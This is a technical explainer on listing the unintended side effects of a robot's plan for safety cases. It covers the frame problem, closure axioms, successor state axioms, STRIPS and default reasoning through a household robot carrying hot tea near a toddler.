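# Listing the unintended effects of a robot's plan for safety assurance

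## Why a robot's plan does not say what it leaves unchanged

Side-effect analysis of a robot's plan means finding out, before the robot moves, what the plan will change beyond its goal, and giving grounds for believing that nothing else will change. It combines safety engineering with reasoning about action and change, a branch of artificial intelligence that uses formal logic to describe what actions do. In *Reasoning about Action and Change*, Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) count this branch among the first subjects AI researchers took up, and they single out a 1969 paper as seminal. One of that paper's examples is a telephone call.

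A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as hot tea within a small child's reach. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a final-draft standard for robots in personal and commercial use, is about hazards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* both define the term in essentially this way.

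A list of side effects could be used in both, but it is hard to derive from a plan, because even a correct plan that carefully describes every step covers only what changes. The safety engineer also wants to know what stays the same.

### A tray, a cup and a toddler

In a fictional example, a household robot must bring a tray, T, from the kitchen counter to the hall. A cup of hot tea, C, is on the tray, and a toddler is in the hall. A door separates the two rooms, and the robot can reach both the door and the counter from one spot.

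The robot has five types of action: open door, close door, pick up, put down and walk. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, and the robot's plan has five steps:

1. Open the door.
2. Pick up T.
3. Walk to the doorway.
4. Walk to the hall.
5. Put T on a low table.

The *goal* is the condition the plan has to bring about. Here it is at(T, hall), which means "the tray is in the hall".

To reason about the plan, an engineer needs a model containing facts that can change over time. Researchers call these facts *fluents*, and the tray model has six.

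| Fluent | Meaning | At the start |
|---|---|---|
| at(x, p) | x is at place p | robot, T and C in the kitchen; toddler in the hall |
| holding(x) | the robot holds x | nothing |
| on(x, y) | x rests on y | T on the counter, C on T |
| open(door) | the door is open | false |
| reach(x) | x is within the toddler's reach | false for T and C |
| blocked(doorway) | something obstructs the doorway | false |

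A *state* is the value of every fluent in the model at one moment, so the last column of the table describes a state. An action takes the model from one state to the next. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must be true beforehand, and its *effects* are the changes it makes. For example, the preconditions for picking up the tray are that the robot is next to it and holding nothing. The effects are that the robot is holding the tray and the tray is no longer on the counter.

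Describing actions by their effects in this way is shorter than listing every state and what the action turns it into. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of ten light bulbs, each on or off. They make 1,024 possible states, yet flipping one switch changes one bulb, so anyone describing the flip would rather mention only that bulb. A human reader assumes that the other nine stay as they were, but in a proof that assumption has to be stated.

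### The telephone call

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) ran into this problem while trying to prove that one person can get into conversation with another by looking up the other's number in the telephone book and dialling it. The proof looks trivial, and they wrote down the premises that seemed necessary. The caller has a telephone and a telephone book. The other person is at home, and the book lists their number. If the caller has the book and it lists the number, then after looking it up the caller has the correct number in mind. If the other person is at home and the caller has a telephone, then dialling that person's number puts the two in conversation.

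These premises do not imply that the two ever talk. Dialling has two preconditions that must hold when the caller dials: the caller has a telephone, and the other person is at home. The premises establish that both held before the caller opened the book, but not that they still hold afterwards.

In deductive logic, a conclusion follows from premises only if it is true in every conceivable circumstance in which all the premises are true. Every premise on the list is true in a world where consulting a telephone book makes telephones vanish, and in a world where it makes the person being called leave the house. Both worlds are absurd, but the proof fails because the premises don't rule them out.

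*The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a smaller example, which suggests that a proof should not assume an action changes only what its description mentions. Suppose that a model has one statement for the effect of painting (the object takes on the new colour) and one for the effect of moving (the object is at the new position). Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The two statements are enough to prove that the object ends up in the garden, but not that it ends up blue, because neither rules out that moving an object changes its colour. Moving sometimes does change the colour, for example when the new position is inside a pot of paint.

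McCarthy and Hayes repaired their proof by hand. They rewrote the premise about looking up a number to include what the action leaves unchanged, namely that the other person stays where he was and the caller still has whatever he had. They called the additional hypotheses "quite ad hoc", but a more serious problem is that the rewritten premise may be false. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, points out that in a world with several agents nothing guarantees that the other person will stay put while the caller leafs through the book. He could leave home for reasons unrelated to the look-up, and the rewritten premise rules that out for as long as the look-up lasts.

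The tray plan has the same gap. The robot opens the door in step 1, then picks up the tray, and needs the door to be open in step 3. The effects of picking up a tray include nothing about doors, so an engineer cannot prove from the effects alone that the door is still open when the robot sets off, or that the robot still has the tray when it reaches the hall. Schubert's complaint also applies here, since a toddler is at least as likely to wander about as a person waiting at home for a call.

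### The frame problem and its neighbours

McCarthy and Hayes named the general difficulty the *frame problem*. In its technical form, it is the problem of describing in logic what actions change without also writing a great many statements about what they obviously do not change. A *frame axiom* states that a particular action leaves a particular fluent unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes calculated that *n* actions and *m* fluents might need *mn* frame axioms. The tray example needs at most 5 × 6 = 30, which an engineer could write out in an afternoon. A model with 200 types of action and 1,000 fluents would have 200,000 pairs, and nearly all of them would need a frame axiom because most actions leave most fluents unchanged.

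In a 1987 remark that Schubert quotes, Hayes wanted an economical and principled way to state what an action changes "without having to explicitly list all the things it doesn't change as well". Logicians have since found several, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved. It distinguishes this from a wider problem, taken up by philosophers and still open, of how a robot could determine that it had revised all its beliefs to match the consequences of its actions. The distinction matters for safety because a compact way to state that nothing else changes saves work but does not ensure that the statement is true.

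Two other problems in the same literature are easy to confuse with this one. The *ramification problem* is about things that do change. Ginsberg and Smith explain in *Reasoning About Action II* that it arises because no one can reasonably record all of these changes explicitly for every action. Some are indirect effects, as when the cup moves to the hall because it is standing on the tray and the tray moves there. The *qualification problem* is about preconditions that no one has listed. McCarthy's example in *Circumscription* is a rowboat, which will take people across a river only if it has oars and rowlocks, these are unbroken and fit each other, and any number of other requirements are met that someone will think of later.

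The telephone call also has unlisted preconditions. McCarthy and Hayes noted that the page with the number might be missing, that the caller might be blind, that the telephone company might have printed the wrong number, and that they could extend this list indefinitely. They wrote of "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong", and warned that their own ideas for dealing with it were tentative and might prove useless. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues distinguish this problem, the qualification problem, from the frame problem by the stage at which it arises. In their view, the frame problem is about notation and arises once someone has chosen the fluents and needs a decent way to write the actions down. The qualification problem arises earlier, when someone decides what to put in the model, and it reflects the difference between a physical situation and any representation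 of it.

### Side effects in the model and in the world

That difference also determines what should count as a side effect. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise informally define a side effect of a plan as any change in the real world that executing the plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe.

Under this definition, a side effect may be harmful, harmless or welcome. The open door is a side effect of the tray plan because the goal, at(T, hall), includes nothing about doors, even though the robot could not have reached the hall with the door closed. Temporary changes also count, such as the robot blocking the doorway for ten seconds on its way through. A change counts only if the plan causes it. If the toddler would have walked to the other end of the hall anyway, her walk is not a side effect, though it may greatly affect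 how close the tea ends up to her hands.

The standard example in AI safety research is a robot that is told to move somewhere and breaks a valuable vase in its way. Klassen and colleagues observe that people have often built the planning model and the goal together, by hand, and that such a model may include only the effects that bear on reaching the goal. This helps explain how a careful engineer can miss the problem. The model leaves out the vase because computing a route doesn't require it, so a plan that is correct according to the model can still break the vase. A model built for finding plans is therefore an unreliable place to look for side effects, even when it does that job very well.

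Klassen and colleagues emphasized the words "in the real world" in the definition because they did not want to assume that the model agrees with the world, and a plan can have side effects that an inaccurate model fails to predict. With the tray, this can happen in two ways. The model may contain the right fluent but give it the wrong value. For example, the engineer may have judged that a cup in the middle of the low table is out of the toddler's reach, but the toddler may have grown enough to reach it. Or the model may have no fluent for the change at all. A robot that walks with a full cup may spill some tea, and none of the six fluents is about spilled tea or a wet floor, so correct reasoning from the model cannot put the wet floor on the list. A proof that "nothing else changes" would still succeed, because in the model "nothing else" means "no other value of these six fluents".

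The predicted list can also contain a change that does not last. The model may predict that the door stays open after step 1, when the real door swings shut on a spring. An engineer would then be mistaken in counting on the door to stay open, say so that a parent in the kitchen could see into the hall.

McCarthy and Hayes defined a *situation* as the complete state of the universe at an instant, but acknowledged that the universe is too large to describe completely, so we can only give some facts about a situation. A state in the tray model is a small set of such facts. McCarthy and Hayes also warned that the result of an action no one has performed is defined only in certain representations of the world, some of which may be better than others, and not in the world itself.

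A wrong model is tolerable in planning, where the robot fails to deliver the tray and someone tries again. It is more serious for safety assurance, because the definitions of a safety case from BSI and the UK Ministry of Defence both tie the claim of safety to a particular operating environment, which here is a real kitchen and a real hall with a child in it. An engineer who wants to claim that the tray plan changes nothing else must therefore show that the list contains every change that follows from the model, and that the model leaves out nothing that matters in the house. Logic can settle the first claim, but the second requires the engineer to inspect the house.

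## Stating what each action changes and what it cannot change

To prove that the door is still open after the robot picks up the tray, an engineer needs a premise that links picking things up to doors. Logicians have found several ways to write such premises. Some are much shorter than others, but for safety work, length matters less than what happens when the engineer forgets something.

The usual notation is the *situation calculus*, the logical language of McCarthy and Hayes's telephone proof. Every fluent takes the state as an extra argument, so open(door, s) means "the door is open in state s". The expression do(a, s) stands for the state that results when the robot does action a in state s. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or", while → means "if … then" and ↔ means "if and only if". A formula holds for every value of its variables. To keep the formulas short, we assume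 throughout that the preconditions of each action are true.

### Frame axioms

An effect axiom covers what an action changes:

holding(x, do(pickup(x), s))

After picking up x, the robot is holding x. A frame axiom covers something that the action leaves alone:

open(door, s) → open(door, do(pickup(x), s))

If the door is open, it is still open after the robot picks something up. This is the premise that the tray proof lacked. It does nothing for a closed door, so the engineer may also need its mirror image:

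¬open(door, s) → ¬open(door, do(pickup(x), s))

Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, put the number of frame axioms at about 2 × A × F for A actions and F fluents, counting both the axioms for fluents that stay true and those for fluents that stay false. This raises the maximum for the tray example from 30 frame axioms to 60. A few of these do not hold, since opening the door does not leave a closed door closed.

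Others are true only under a condition. Picking up the tray takes it off the counter but leaves the cup standing on it:

on(x, y, s) ∧ x ≠ z → on(x, y, do(pickup(z), s))

If x rests on y and the robot picks up z, where x ≠ z, then x still rests on y. Without the condition x ≠ z, an engineer could prove that a tray in the robot's gripper is still on the counter.

Kowalski found a way to shorten the list in 1979. Schubert notes that a logician who treats fluents as objects can cover everything that one action leaves unchanged with a single formula. But whoever writes the formula still has to be right about every fluent, and a frame axiom can be false for reasons that have little to do with the action it names. Schubert points out that "Walking does not change what the robot is holding" is true of a robot that does one thing at a time but false of one that can walk and drop things simultaneously,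 because an object it holds at the start of the walk may be on the floor by the end.

### Explanation closure

In 1987 Andrew Haas proposed starting from the change instead of the action. For each change, the engineer lists every action that could bring it about. Schubert's main example is about a robot that stops holding something:

holding(x, s) ∧ ¬holding(x, do(a, s)) → a = putdown(x) ∨ a = drop(x)

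If the robot was holding x before action a and is not holding it afterwards, then a was either putting x down or dropping it. Schubert called this an *explanation-closure axiom* because it gives a complete set of possible explanations for the change. The tray robot has no action for dropping things, so in its version of the axiom, a must be putdown(x).

Nothing in the axiom is about walking, yet it is enough to prove that the robot still has the tray after it walks from the kitchen to the doorway. The proof, adapted from Schubert's, goes as follows:

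1. Suppose that the robot is not holding T after the walk.
2. It was holding T before the walk, so it has stopped holding T. By the closure axiom, the action was putdown(T).
3. The action was also walk(kitchen, doorway), so walk(kitchen, doorway) = putdown(T).
4. But these are different actions. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false, and the robot is still holding T.

Step 4 needs a premise of its own. In logic, two names can refer to one thing, as "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus. Without a premise to the contrary, walking to the doorway could be the same action as putting down the tray, and the proof would stop at step 3. Schubert therefore adds that actions with different names are different, and that actions with the same name are different if their arguments are:

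walk(p, q) ≠ putdown(x)

putdown(x) = putdown(y) → x = y

An engineer can also use the rule about arguments, and the fact that the cup is not the tray, to prove that putting down the cup is not a way of letting go of the tray.

Reasoning from these seemingly trivial premises can go wrong on a real robot. Suppose the walking software opens the gripper to free an arm when the robot stumbles. A walk can then end with the tray on the floor, so the closure axiom should have listed walking as an explanation. Schubert's proof assumes a robot that performs one primitive action at a time, and he concedes that the choice of which actions to call primitive is rather arbitrary.

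A model needs two closure axioms per fluent, one for becoming true and one for becoming false, so the tray example needs 12.

| Fluent | Only these actions can make it true | Only these actions can make it false |
|---|---|---|
| open(door) | open door | close door |
| holding(x) | pick up x | put down x |
| on(x, y) | put down x | pick up x |
| at(x, p) | walk to p, if x is the robot or travels with it | walk away from p, if x is the robot or travels with it |
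| reach(x) | pick up, put down or walk, if this moves x | pick up, put down or walk, if this moves x |
| blocked(doorway) | walk to the doorway; put something down in it | walk away from the doorway; pick up what is standing in it |

The row for reach(x) deliberately includes actions that may not change it. Picking up the tray probably won't bring it closer to a toddler in another room, but listing the action is safe. A closure axiom only rules out changes, so an extra explanation weakens the axiom and can't make a true one false. The extra entry may stop the engineer from proving that something stays the same, but it won't lead to a false proof.

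The saving over frame axioms grows with the model. With 200 types of action and 1,000 fluents, there could be 400,000 frame axioms but only 2,000 closure axioms. The closure axioms could be very long, but Schubert argues that they usually aren't, because few actions change any given fluent. He also argues that their total length should be of the same order as that of the effect axioms. He describes this claim as "quite vague" and his argument for it as intuitive and empirical.

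He also thinks closure axioms are natural to write. Asked why the grass is wet, people quickly suggest rain, a sprinkler, dew or melted snow, which covers nearly all the causes. An engineer can likewise ask people who know the house how the door could come to be closed. They may well mention a draught, which the engineer might not think of when going through the robot's actions one by one.

Closure axioms are often criticised because any addition to the model may make them false. An axiom stating that only painting and wallpapering can change a wall's colour needs revising once someone thinks of tiles or panelling. Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, replies that effect axioms have the same weakness. "Painting a wall changes its colour" needs revising once someone thinks of dried-out paint or a brush of the wrong size, and few researchers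 have given up effect axioms for that reason. The reply is fair as a point about logic, but the two mistakes have different consequences for safety. An engineer with a faulty effect axiom may expect a change that never happens, whereas one with a faulty closure axiom may prove that a change is impossible when it can in fact happen.

### Successor state axioms

Raymond Reiter combined effect axioms and closure axioms into a single statement for each fluent. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 2018) illustrates the method with the fluent "broken". In its example, a fragile object breaks if a robot drops it, and any object breaks if a bomb explodes next to it. An object stops being broken if a robot repairs it.

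The derivation starts by collecting the effect axioms into two conditions. Let P(x, a, s) be the condition under which action a makes x broken:

P(x, a, s): (a = drop(x) ∧ fragile(x)) ∨ (a = explode(b) ∧ next-to(b, x, s)), for some bomb b

Let N(x, a, s) be the condition under which action a makes x unbroken, which here is simply a = repair(x). The effect axioms then become:

P(x, a, s) → broken(x, do(a, s))

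N(x, a, s) → ¬broken(x, do(a, s))

So far there is nothing about non-change. The next step is the *completeness assumption*: P and N cover every condition under which any action changes whether x is broken. Brachman and Levesque express it as two closure axioms:

¬broken(x, s) ∧ broken(x, do(a, s)) → P(x, a, s)

broken(x, s) ∧ ¬broken(x, do(a, s)) → N(x, a, s)

An action can break an object x only if condition P is true, and it can repair x only if condition N is true. These axioms have been called disguised frame axioms because each can be rearranged into a statement of what stays the same. For example, a broken object stays broken after any action for which N is false.

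Two further requirements are that actions with different names are different actions, as in the proof about the tray, and that P and N are never true together, since otherwise an object would end up both broken and not broken. All four formulas together are then equivalent to one *successor state axiom*:

broken(x, do(a, s)) ↔ P(x, a, s) ∨ (broken(x, s) ∧ ¬N(x, a, s))

An object is broken after an action if and only if the action broke it, or it was already broken and the action did not repair it. This is equivalent to the effect and closure axioms combined. If the action breaks the object (P is true), the effect axiom implies that it is broken afterward. If the action repairs it (N is true), the effect axiom implies that it is unbroken. If the object was already broken and N is false, a closure axiom implies that it is still broken. If it was unbroken and P is false, the other closure axiom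 implies that it is still unbroken.

For the door in the tray example, the successor state axiom is short:

open(door, do(a, s)) ↔ a = open-door ∨ (open(door, s) ∧ a ≠ close-door)

The door is open after step 1 of the plan. Step 2 is picking up the tray, not closing the door, so the door is still open after step 2. Six successor state axioms replace the 60 frame axioms. The engineer also needs one precondition axiom for each of the five types of action, plus the axioms about names. According to Brachman and Levesque, the length of a successor state axiom is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect the fluent.

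The brevity depends on the completeness assumption, which testing can't establish. An engineer can drop a few fragile cups to test the effect axiom that dropping one breaks it, but the completeness assumption is about every action that nobody has listed.

Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* gives a small example of how much can follow from assuming that the effect axioms are complete. Alice is in a room, and Bob enters it. The only effect axiom is that a person who enters will be in the room. If this is complete, nothing can cause a person to stop being in the room, so the resulting closure axiom rules out leaving. This is harmless in a puzzle, but in the tray example, a program that generated the closure axioms from the robot's five actions would also produce a proof that the toddler can't leave the hall.

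Bacchus and colleagues describe another way the assumption can fail. A model may contain constraints that hold in every state, such as "if x is on y, then y is not on x". Such a constraint can imply effects that are missing from the effect axioms, such as a cup moving because its tray moves. The list of effect axioms is then incomplete even though the engineer made no mistake about any single action.

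Successor state axioms also work best for actions with one definite outcome. A robot told to advance 0.7 metres may move 0.8. Bacchus and colleagues therefore treat the command as a choice among many exact actions of the form advance(x, y), where x is the distance commanded and y the distance moved. The axiom for position uses only y, which the robot does not control. The engineer can still prove a conclusion about an imprecise robot by showing that it holds for every y that could occur, provided that the assumed range of y is correct.

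### Assuming that facts persist

In STRIPS, a planning system that Fikes and Nilsson described in 1971, each action has an add list of facts that become true and a delete list of facts that stop being true. When the robot picks up tray T, the program deletes on(T, counter), adds holding(T) and keeps every other fact. STRIPS needs no axioms about non-change because it assumes that any fact on neither list persists. This is the *STRIPS assumption*, which Schubert calls the "sleeping dog" strategy. It is very fast because the program does no work for facts that stay the same.

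Assuming that an action changes only the facts on its add and delete lists can hide a hazard. The last step of the tray plan puts the tray on a low table. An engineer who wrote the lists to find plans would delete holding(T) and add on(T, table). The fact reach(C), that the toddler can reach the cup of hot tea, is false at the start because the cup is in the kitchen. It is on neither list, so it remains false, and the program records the tea as out of the toddler's reach when it is on a low table in the hall with her. Nobody wrote down that putting a tray on a table leaves reach(C) unchanged, so a reviewer has no statement to dispute.

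Schubert shows how to make the strategy logically sound by using closure axioms as "sentries". After each action, the program looks up which fluents the action could have changed. For each one, it briefly tries to prove either that the fluent changed or that it didn't. If it can't prove either, it marks the fluent with a question mark instead of carrying over the old value. In the tray example, putting something down is one of the listed explanations for a change in reach(C), so the program would mark reach(C) as questionable.

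Other researchers tried to put the assumption of persistence into the logic itself. In 1980 Reiter proposed the *frame default*. Roughly, as Lifschitz paraphrases it, if a property holds before an action, and it is consistent to assume that it still holds afterwards, then we conclude that it does. This is a form of *default reasoning*, in which people draw a conclusion because they have no evidence against it, and withdraw it if evidence turns up. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives the example of a student who typically meets his advisor on Thursdays. He concludes that they will meet next Thursday, but changes his mind when he learns that the advisor will be out of town.

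McCarthy's version used *circumscription*, a method that makes a chosen predicate true of as little as possible. The predicate here is ab, for "abnormal":

holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, do(a, s))

If fact f holds before action a, and nothing is abnormal about f and a in that state, then f still holds afterwards. A history that satisfies the axioms is minimal if no other such history has only a proper subset of its abnormalities. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal history.

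Hanks and McDermott tested this on what became known as the *Yale shooting problem*. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. Loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, which is abnormal with respect to staying alive. No axiom mentions any effect of waiting, so the person ought to die. But there are two minimal histories:

| Action | Expected history | Unwanted history |
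|---|---|---|
| Load | the gun becomes loaded | the gun becomes loaded |
| Wait | the gun stays loaded | the gun becomes unloaded (abnormal) |
| Shoot | the person dies (abnormal) | the person stays alive |

Each history has one abnormality, different from the other's, so neither counts as more normal. Since the person survives in one of them, minimising change fails to predict the plan's most important effect, the person's death. The same problem could arise in a kitchen if a robot switches on a hob, waits, and puts a towel on it. In one minimal history the towel burns, and in another the hob switches itself off during the wait.

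Hanks and McDermott concluded that the logics they considered were inherently unable to represent this kind of reasoning. Lifschitz considers their result narrower, because when they restated the problem in default logic, they kept the abnormality predicate instead of using Reiter's frame default, so they never showed that the frame default fails. Researchers later found that the programming language Prolog can partly implement default logic, and they built programs called answer set solvers that can reason with a version of the frame default. Lifschitz thinks this work vindicated the frame default. Default reasoning is therefore practical today, though its conclusions still depend on there being no contrary evidence.

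Closure axioms deal with the shooting directly. In Schubert's version, where the victim is a turkey, a loaded gun becomes unloaded only if someone fires it, unloads it or spins its chamber. Joe loads the gun from time 4 to time 6, fires it from time 10 to time 12, and does nothing else. None of those three actions occurs between 6 and 10, so the gun is still loaded at 10 and the turkey dies.

"He does nothing else" is a separate premise. Schubert calls it *action closure*, meaning that all the relevant actions are known. An engineer who knows everything that unloads a gun can still be wrong about whether anyone unloaded it. Schubert argues that action closure is often reasonable because the person making a plan can make it true, for instance by being the only one present or having only helpers who won't interfere. In the tray plan, a parent could make it true by keeping the toddler in another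 room. Action closure is much harder to defend when the toddler is in the hall.

### When "undecided" is the right answer

In the shooting problem, minimising change leads to too few conclusions, but it can also lead to too many. Schubert's example is a robot that drops an object. The object will break if it is fragile, but nobody knows whether it is:

holding(x, s) → ¬holding(x, do(drop(x), s)) ∧ (fragile(x) → broken(x, do(drop(x), s)))

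The robot no longer holds the object after dropping it, and if the object is fragile, it is then broken. Schubert adds the closure axiom that an object breaks only if the robot drops it:

¬broken(x, s) ∧ broken(x, do(a, s)) → a = drop(x)

These axioms imply neither that the cup is broken nor that it is intact, which is correct given that its fragility is unknown. An engineer who minimises change would conclude that the cup did not break, because breaking is a change and nothing in the axioms requires it. It would then follow that the cup is not fragile, so the engineer would have inferred a property of its material only from a lack of information about it.

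The closure axiom can also be used to infer an action from its effect. If the object was intact before an unknown action and broken after it, the action must have been dropping it. Schubert notes that the effect axiom and an instruction to minimise change alone imply nothing about what the action was. The closure axiom is therefore more useful for investigating a breakage.

A successor state axiom built from the same effect axiom also leaves the outcome undecided while the object's fragility is unknown. But it makes fragility necessary for breaking, so an engineer who had classified a thick mug as "not fragile" could prove that it survives any fall. Schubert's two separate axioms leave open whether the mug survives.

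His "next-to" problem is more directly about danger. A robot is in a room with two adjacent windows, W1 and W2, and is next to neither. Its goal is to be next to W1 but not W2, and it has an action that moves it next to a chosen window. If it goes to W1, it will also be next to W2 if the software stops it between the windows, but not if the software stops it on the far side of W1. Assuming that facts persist unless an axiom implies otherwise, we would conclude that the robot is still not next to W2.

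In a footnote, Schubert responds to readers who think the robot should simply make this assumption. He asks them to imagine that W1 has its blinds drawn, W2 does not, and the robot knows there is a sniper across the street, "bent on his destruction". A default assumption that is usually right can still be a bad basis for a plan if a single error would be fatal.

His solution is a closure axiom that rules out only what the robot's movement really does rule out. The robot comes to be next to x only if it goes next to some object y that is not remote from x, where "remote" could mean more than four times the greatest distance that counts as "next to":

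¬next-to(R, x, s) ∧ next-to(R, x, do(a, s)) → a = go-next-to(y) ∧ ¬remote(x, y, s), for some y

Suppose the room's door is far from W1 and W2 is close to W1. When the robot goes next to W1, we can infer that it is still not next to the door. We can't infer whether it is next to W2, so the sentry procedure marks "next to W2" with a question mark. Schubert says that STRIPS-like, circumscriptive and default methods would fail to distinguish these two cases.

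Turning the effect axiom into an "if and only if" would also be wrong here. When the robot goes to an object, it ends up next to that object, but it may also end up next to other things, depending on details of its path that the model leaves out. In his later paper, Schubert gives this as a reason for keeping effect axioms and closure axioms separate instead of merging them as Reiter does. An exact map of the floor would avoid the problem only if every action determined exactly where the robot ends up, which Schubert considers unrealistic in a reasonably complex world.

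The fluent reach(C) in the tray example has the same difficulty, with the toddler in place of the sniper. Whether she can reach the cup depends on exactly where the robot puts the tray and how far she can stretch. A useful closure axiom would let the engineer prove that the cup stays out of reach while it is in the kitchen, but would not settle whether she can reach it once the tray is on the low table, so someone would then have to measure the table.

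### Choosing a form for safety work

The main question is what happens when the engineer overlooks an effect. For example, when writing the effect axioms, the engineer might not realize that putting down the tray can bring the cup within the toddler's reach.

| Form | What the engineer writes for the tray, apart from effect axioms | Result of the missing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Frame axioms | up to 60 statements | undecided, unless there is also a false frame axiom |
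| Separate closure axioms | 12 statements | undecided, if the closure axiom lists putting down |
| Successor state axioms | 6 statements, which include the effects | false proof that reach(C) does not change |
| STRIPS lists | add and delete lists for 5 types of action, which include the effects | old value of reach(C) carried over |
| Circumscription | one axiom about abnormality | change ruled out by default, or no clear answer |

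When the engineer writes the closure axioms separately from the effect axioms, an effect goes unnoticed only if they miss it both when asking what putting down a tray does and when asking how a cup could come within reach. It helps if different people answer these two questions. A program that generates the closure axioms from the effect axioms removes this protection, because it copies every omission in the effect axioms into the closure axioms. Generating frame axioms automatically does ensure that none are omitted by accident, which Brachman and Levesque count as an advantage, but it doesn't help with an effect that was missing from the start.

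It is therefore sensible to write separate effect and closure axioms for any fluent that could be relevant to harm, such as reach(x) or blocked(doorway). Successor state axioms suit fluents that few actions affect and whose changes are well understood, such as whether the robot is holding something. The STRIPS assumption is acceptable for fast computation if closure axioms are used to check the results. Default reasoning is useful for drafting a list of expected effects, but the absence of contrary information is weak evidence in a safety case.

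Separate closure axioms are more work to write than add and delete lists, and they leave more questions undecided, each of which someone has to settle by measurement or by changing the plan. Plaisted (2020), in *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting*, warns that successor state axioms get very long if thousands or millions of actions influence a fluent, and that many automatic theorem provers struggle with the equations between actions that these axioms contain. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, notes that they solve only the representational side of the frame problem, which is writing down what does not change. They do not solve the inferential side, which is working out what has stayed the same. This hardly matters with six fluents, but it may matter for a robot that must update thousands of facts after every step.

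A proof that uses a wrong closure axiom still succeeds, but its conclusion is false, so the engineer has to look for the mistake another way. One way is to compare the closure axioms with the effect axioms. If an effect axiom implies that an action can cause a change, but the closure axiom for that change omits the action, the two axioms will contradict each other when the action causes the change. A theorem prover can search for such contradictions before the robot moves.

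Another check is to compare the model with a record of what the robot did. Suppose the door was open before the robot picked up the tray and closed afterwards. The closure axiom implies that the robot closed the door, so picking up the tray would have to be the same action as closing the door, which contradicts the axioms about names. The contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not what. In his later paper, Schubert says he would revise his effect axiom if a wall he painted blue turned green as it dried, but would revise his record of who did what if a prankster hiding in the closet had repainted it red. Similarly, a spring missing from the closure axiom or a parent missing from the record might have closed the door. This check only works if someone looks at the door again, and a false closure axiom about a fluent that nobody observes can go unnoticed for years.

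An engineer can also test a closure axiom by deriving its consequences and checking whether they are absurd. Schubert does this with one of his own, under which an object leaves its location only if the robot walks and either is that object or is carrying it. If the robot only picks up a box, the axiom implies that nothing anywhere has moved in the meantime, which is reasonable for a robot alone in a room but not for the world at large. He considers restricting the axiom to certain objects in the setting of interest, but knows of no principled way to choose them, since even a distant agent may be able to affect an object. The at(x, p) row in the tray table has the same fault, because it implies that the toddler in the hall stays in place while the robot picks up the tray in the kitchen.

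## Finding indirect effects and changes made by others

When the robot carries a tray with a cup on it from the kitchen into the hall, the direct effect is that the robot is in the hall. An engineer may remember to list the tray's new location too. If nobody lists the cup's, a program that keeps every unlisted fact will infer that the cup is both still in the kitchen and on a tray in the hall.

Adding the cup to the effects of walking fixes only this plan, because the next one may have a spoon in the cup, two cups or no tray. *The Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 2000) describes the general case, in which a robot that moves an object also moves everything on top of it, inside it or attached to it. These objects vary with the state, so no fixed list of effects for "walk" can be complete. The closure table for the tray covered them with the phrase "travels with it", which still needs a definition.

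### A robot, a box and a cup

In Schubert's example, a robot is at location L0, next to a blue box with a cup inside, and a doormat is at another location, L1. The robot picks up the box and walks to L2. Schubert proves that the cup ends up at L2, the box is still blue and the doormat has not moved.

He first defines a *rider*. In the notation used so far, y is a rider on x if y is in x or on x, or if x is the robot and is holding y:

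rider(y, x, s) ↔ in(y, x, s) ∨ on(y, x, s) ∨ (x = R ∧ holding(y, s))

An object carries its own parts, its riders and whatever its riders carry:

carries(x, y, s) ↔ integral-part(y, x) ∨ rider(y, x, s) ∨ (rider(z, x, s) ∧ carries(z, y, s)), for some z

The definition refers to itself, so it covers a stack of any height. Finally, a carried object is wherever its carrier is:

carries(x, y, s) ∧ at(x, p, s) → at(y, p, s)

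The proof also needs closure axioms. An object leaves a location only if the robot walks away from there and either is that object or carries it:

at(x, p, s) ∧ ¬at(x, p, do(a, s)) → a = walk(p, q) ∧ (x = R ∨ carries(R, x, s)), for some q

An object stops being in a container only if the robot picks up that object, or picks up something else in the container that carries it:

in(x, y, s) ∧ ¬in(x, y, do(a, s)) → a = pickup(x) ∨ (a = pickup(z) ∧ in(z, y, s) ∧ carries(z, x, s)), for some z

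The proof that the cup moves goes as follows:

1. The robot is next to the box, the box is liftable and the robot is holding nothing, so after the pick-up it is holding the box.
2. Only putting down or dropping the box could end this, so the robot is still holding the box after the walk. The robot is at L2, and so is the box.
3. If the pick-up took the cup out of the box, the robot must have picked up the cup, or something in the box that carried the cup. But the robot picked up the box. Either way, the box would have to be inside itself, which the axioms exclude.
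4. Walking is not picking up, so the cup is still in the box after the walk. The box carries the cup, and the cup is therefore at L2.

Step 3 looks pedantic, but without it the robot might have lifted the cup out of the box while lifting the box.

The other two proofs are shorter. The box could lose its colour only if the robot painted or dyed it, and the robot did neither. The doormat could leave L1 only if the robot walked away from L1, and its only walk started at L0.

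The axioms imply that the cup moves, without any effect axiom about cups. In Schubert's later paper, the cup has an egg in it, and the same axioms imply that the egg moves too. He argues that an engineer needs to describe only one link of a causal chain at a time. Because "carries" is defined in terms of "in", "on" and "holding", the closure axioms for those fluents already explain any change in what carries what.

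Schubert then adds a video camera at L0. The axioms do not imply that the camera is still at L0 after the walk, or that it is no longer there. He considers this correct, because the camera may or may not be attached to the robot. An engineer who gets this result has to inspect the robot to see whether the camera is attached, and add the answer as a premise.

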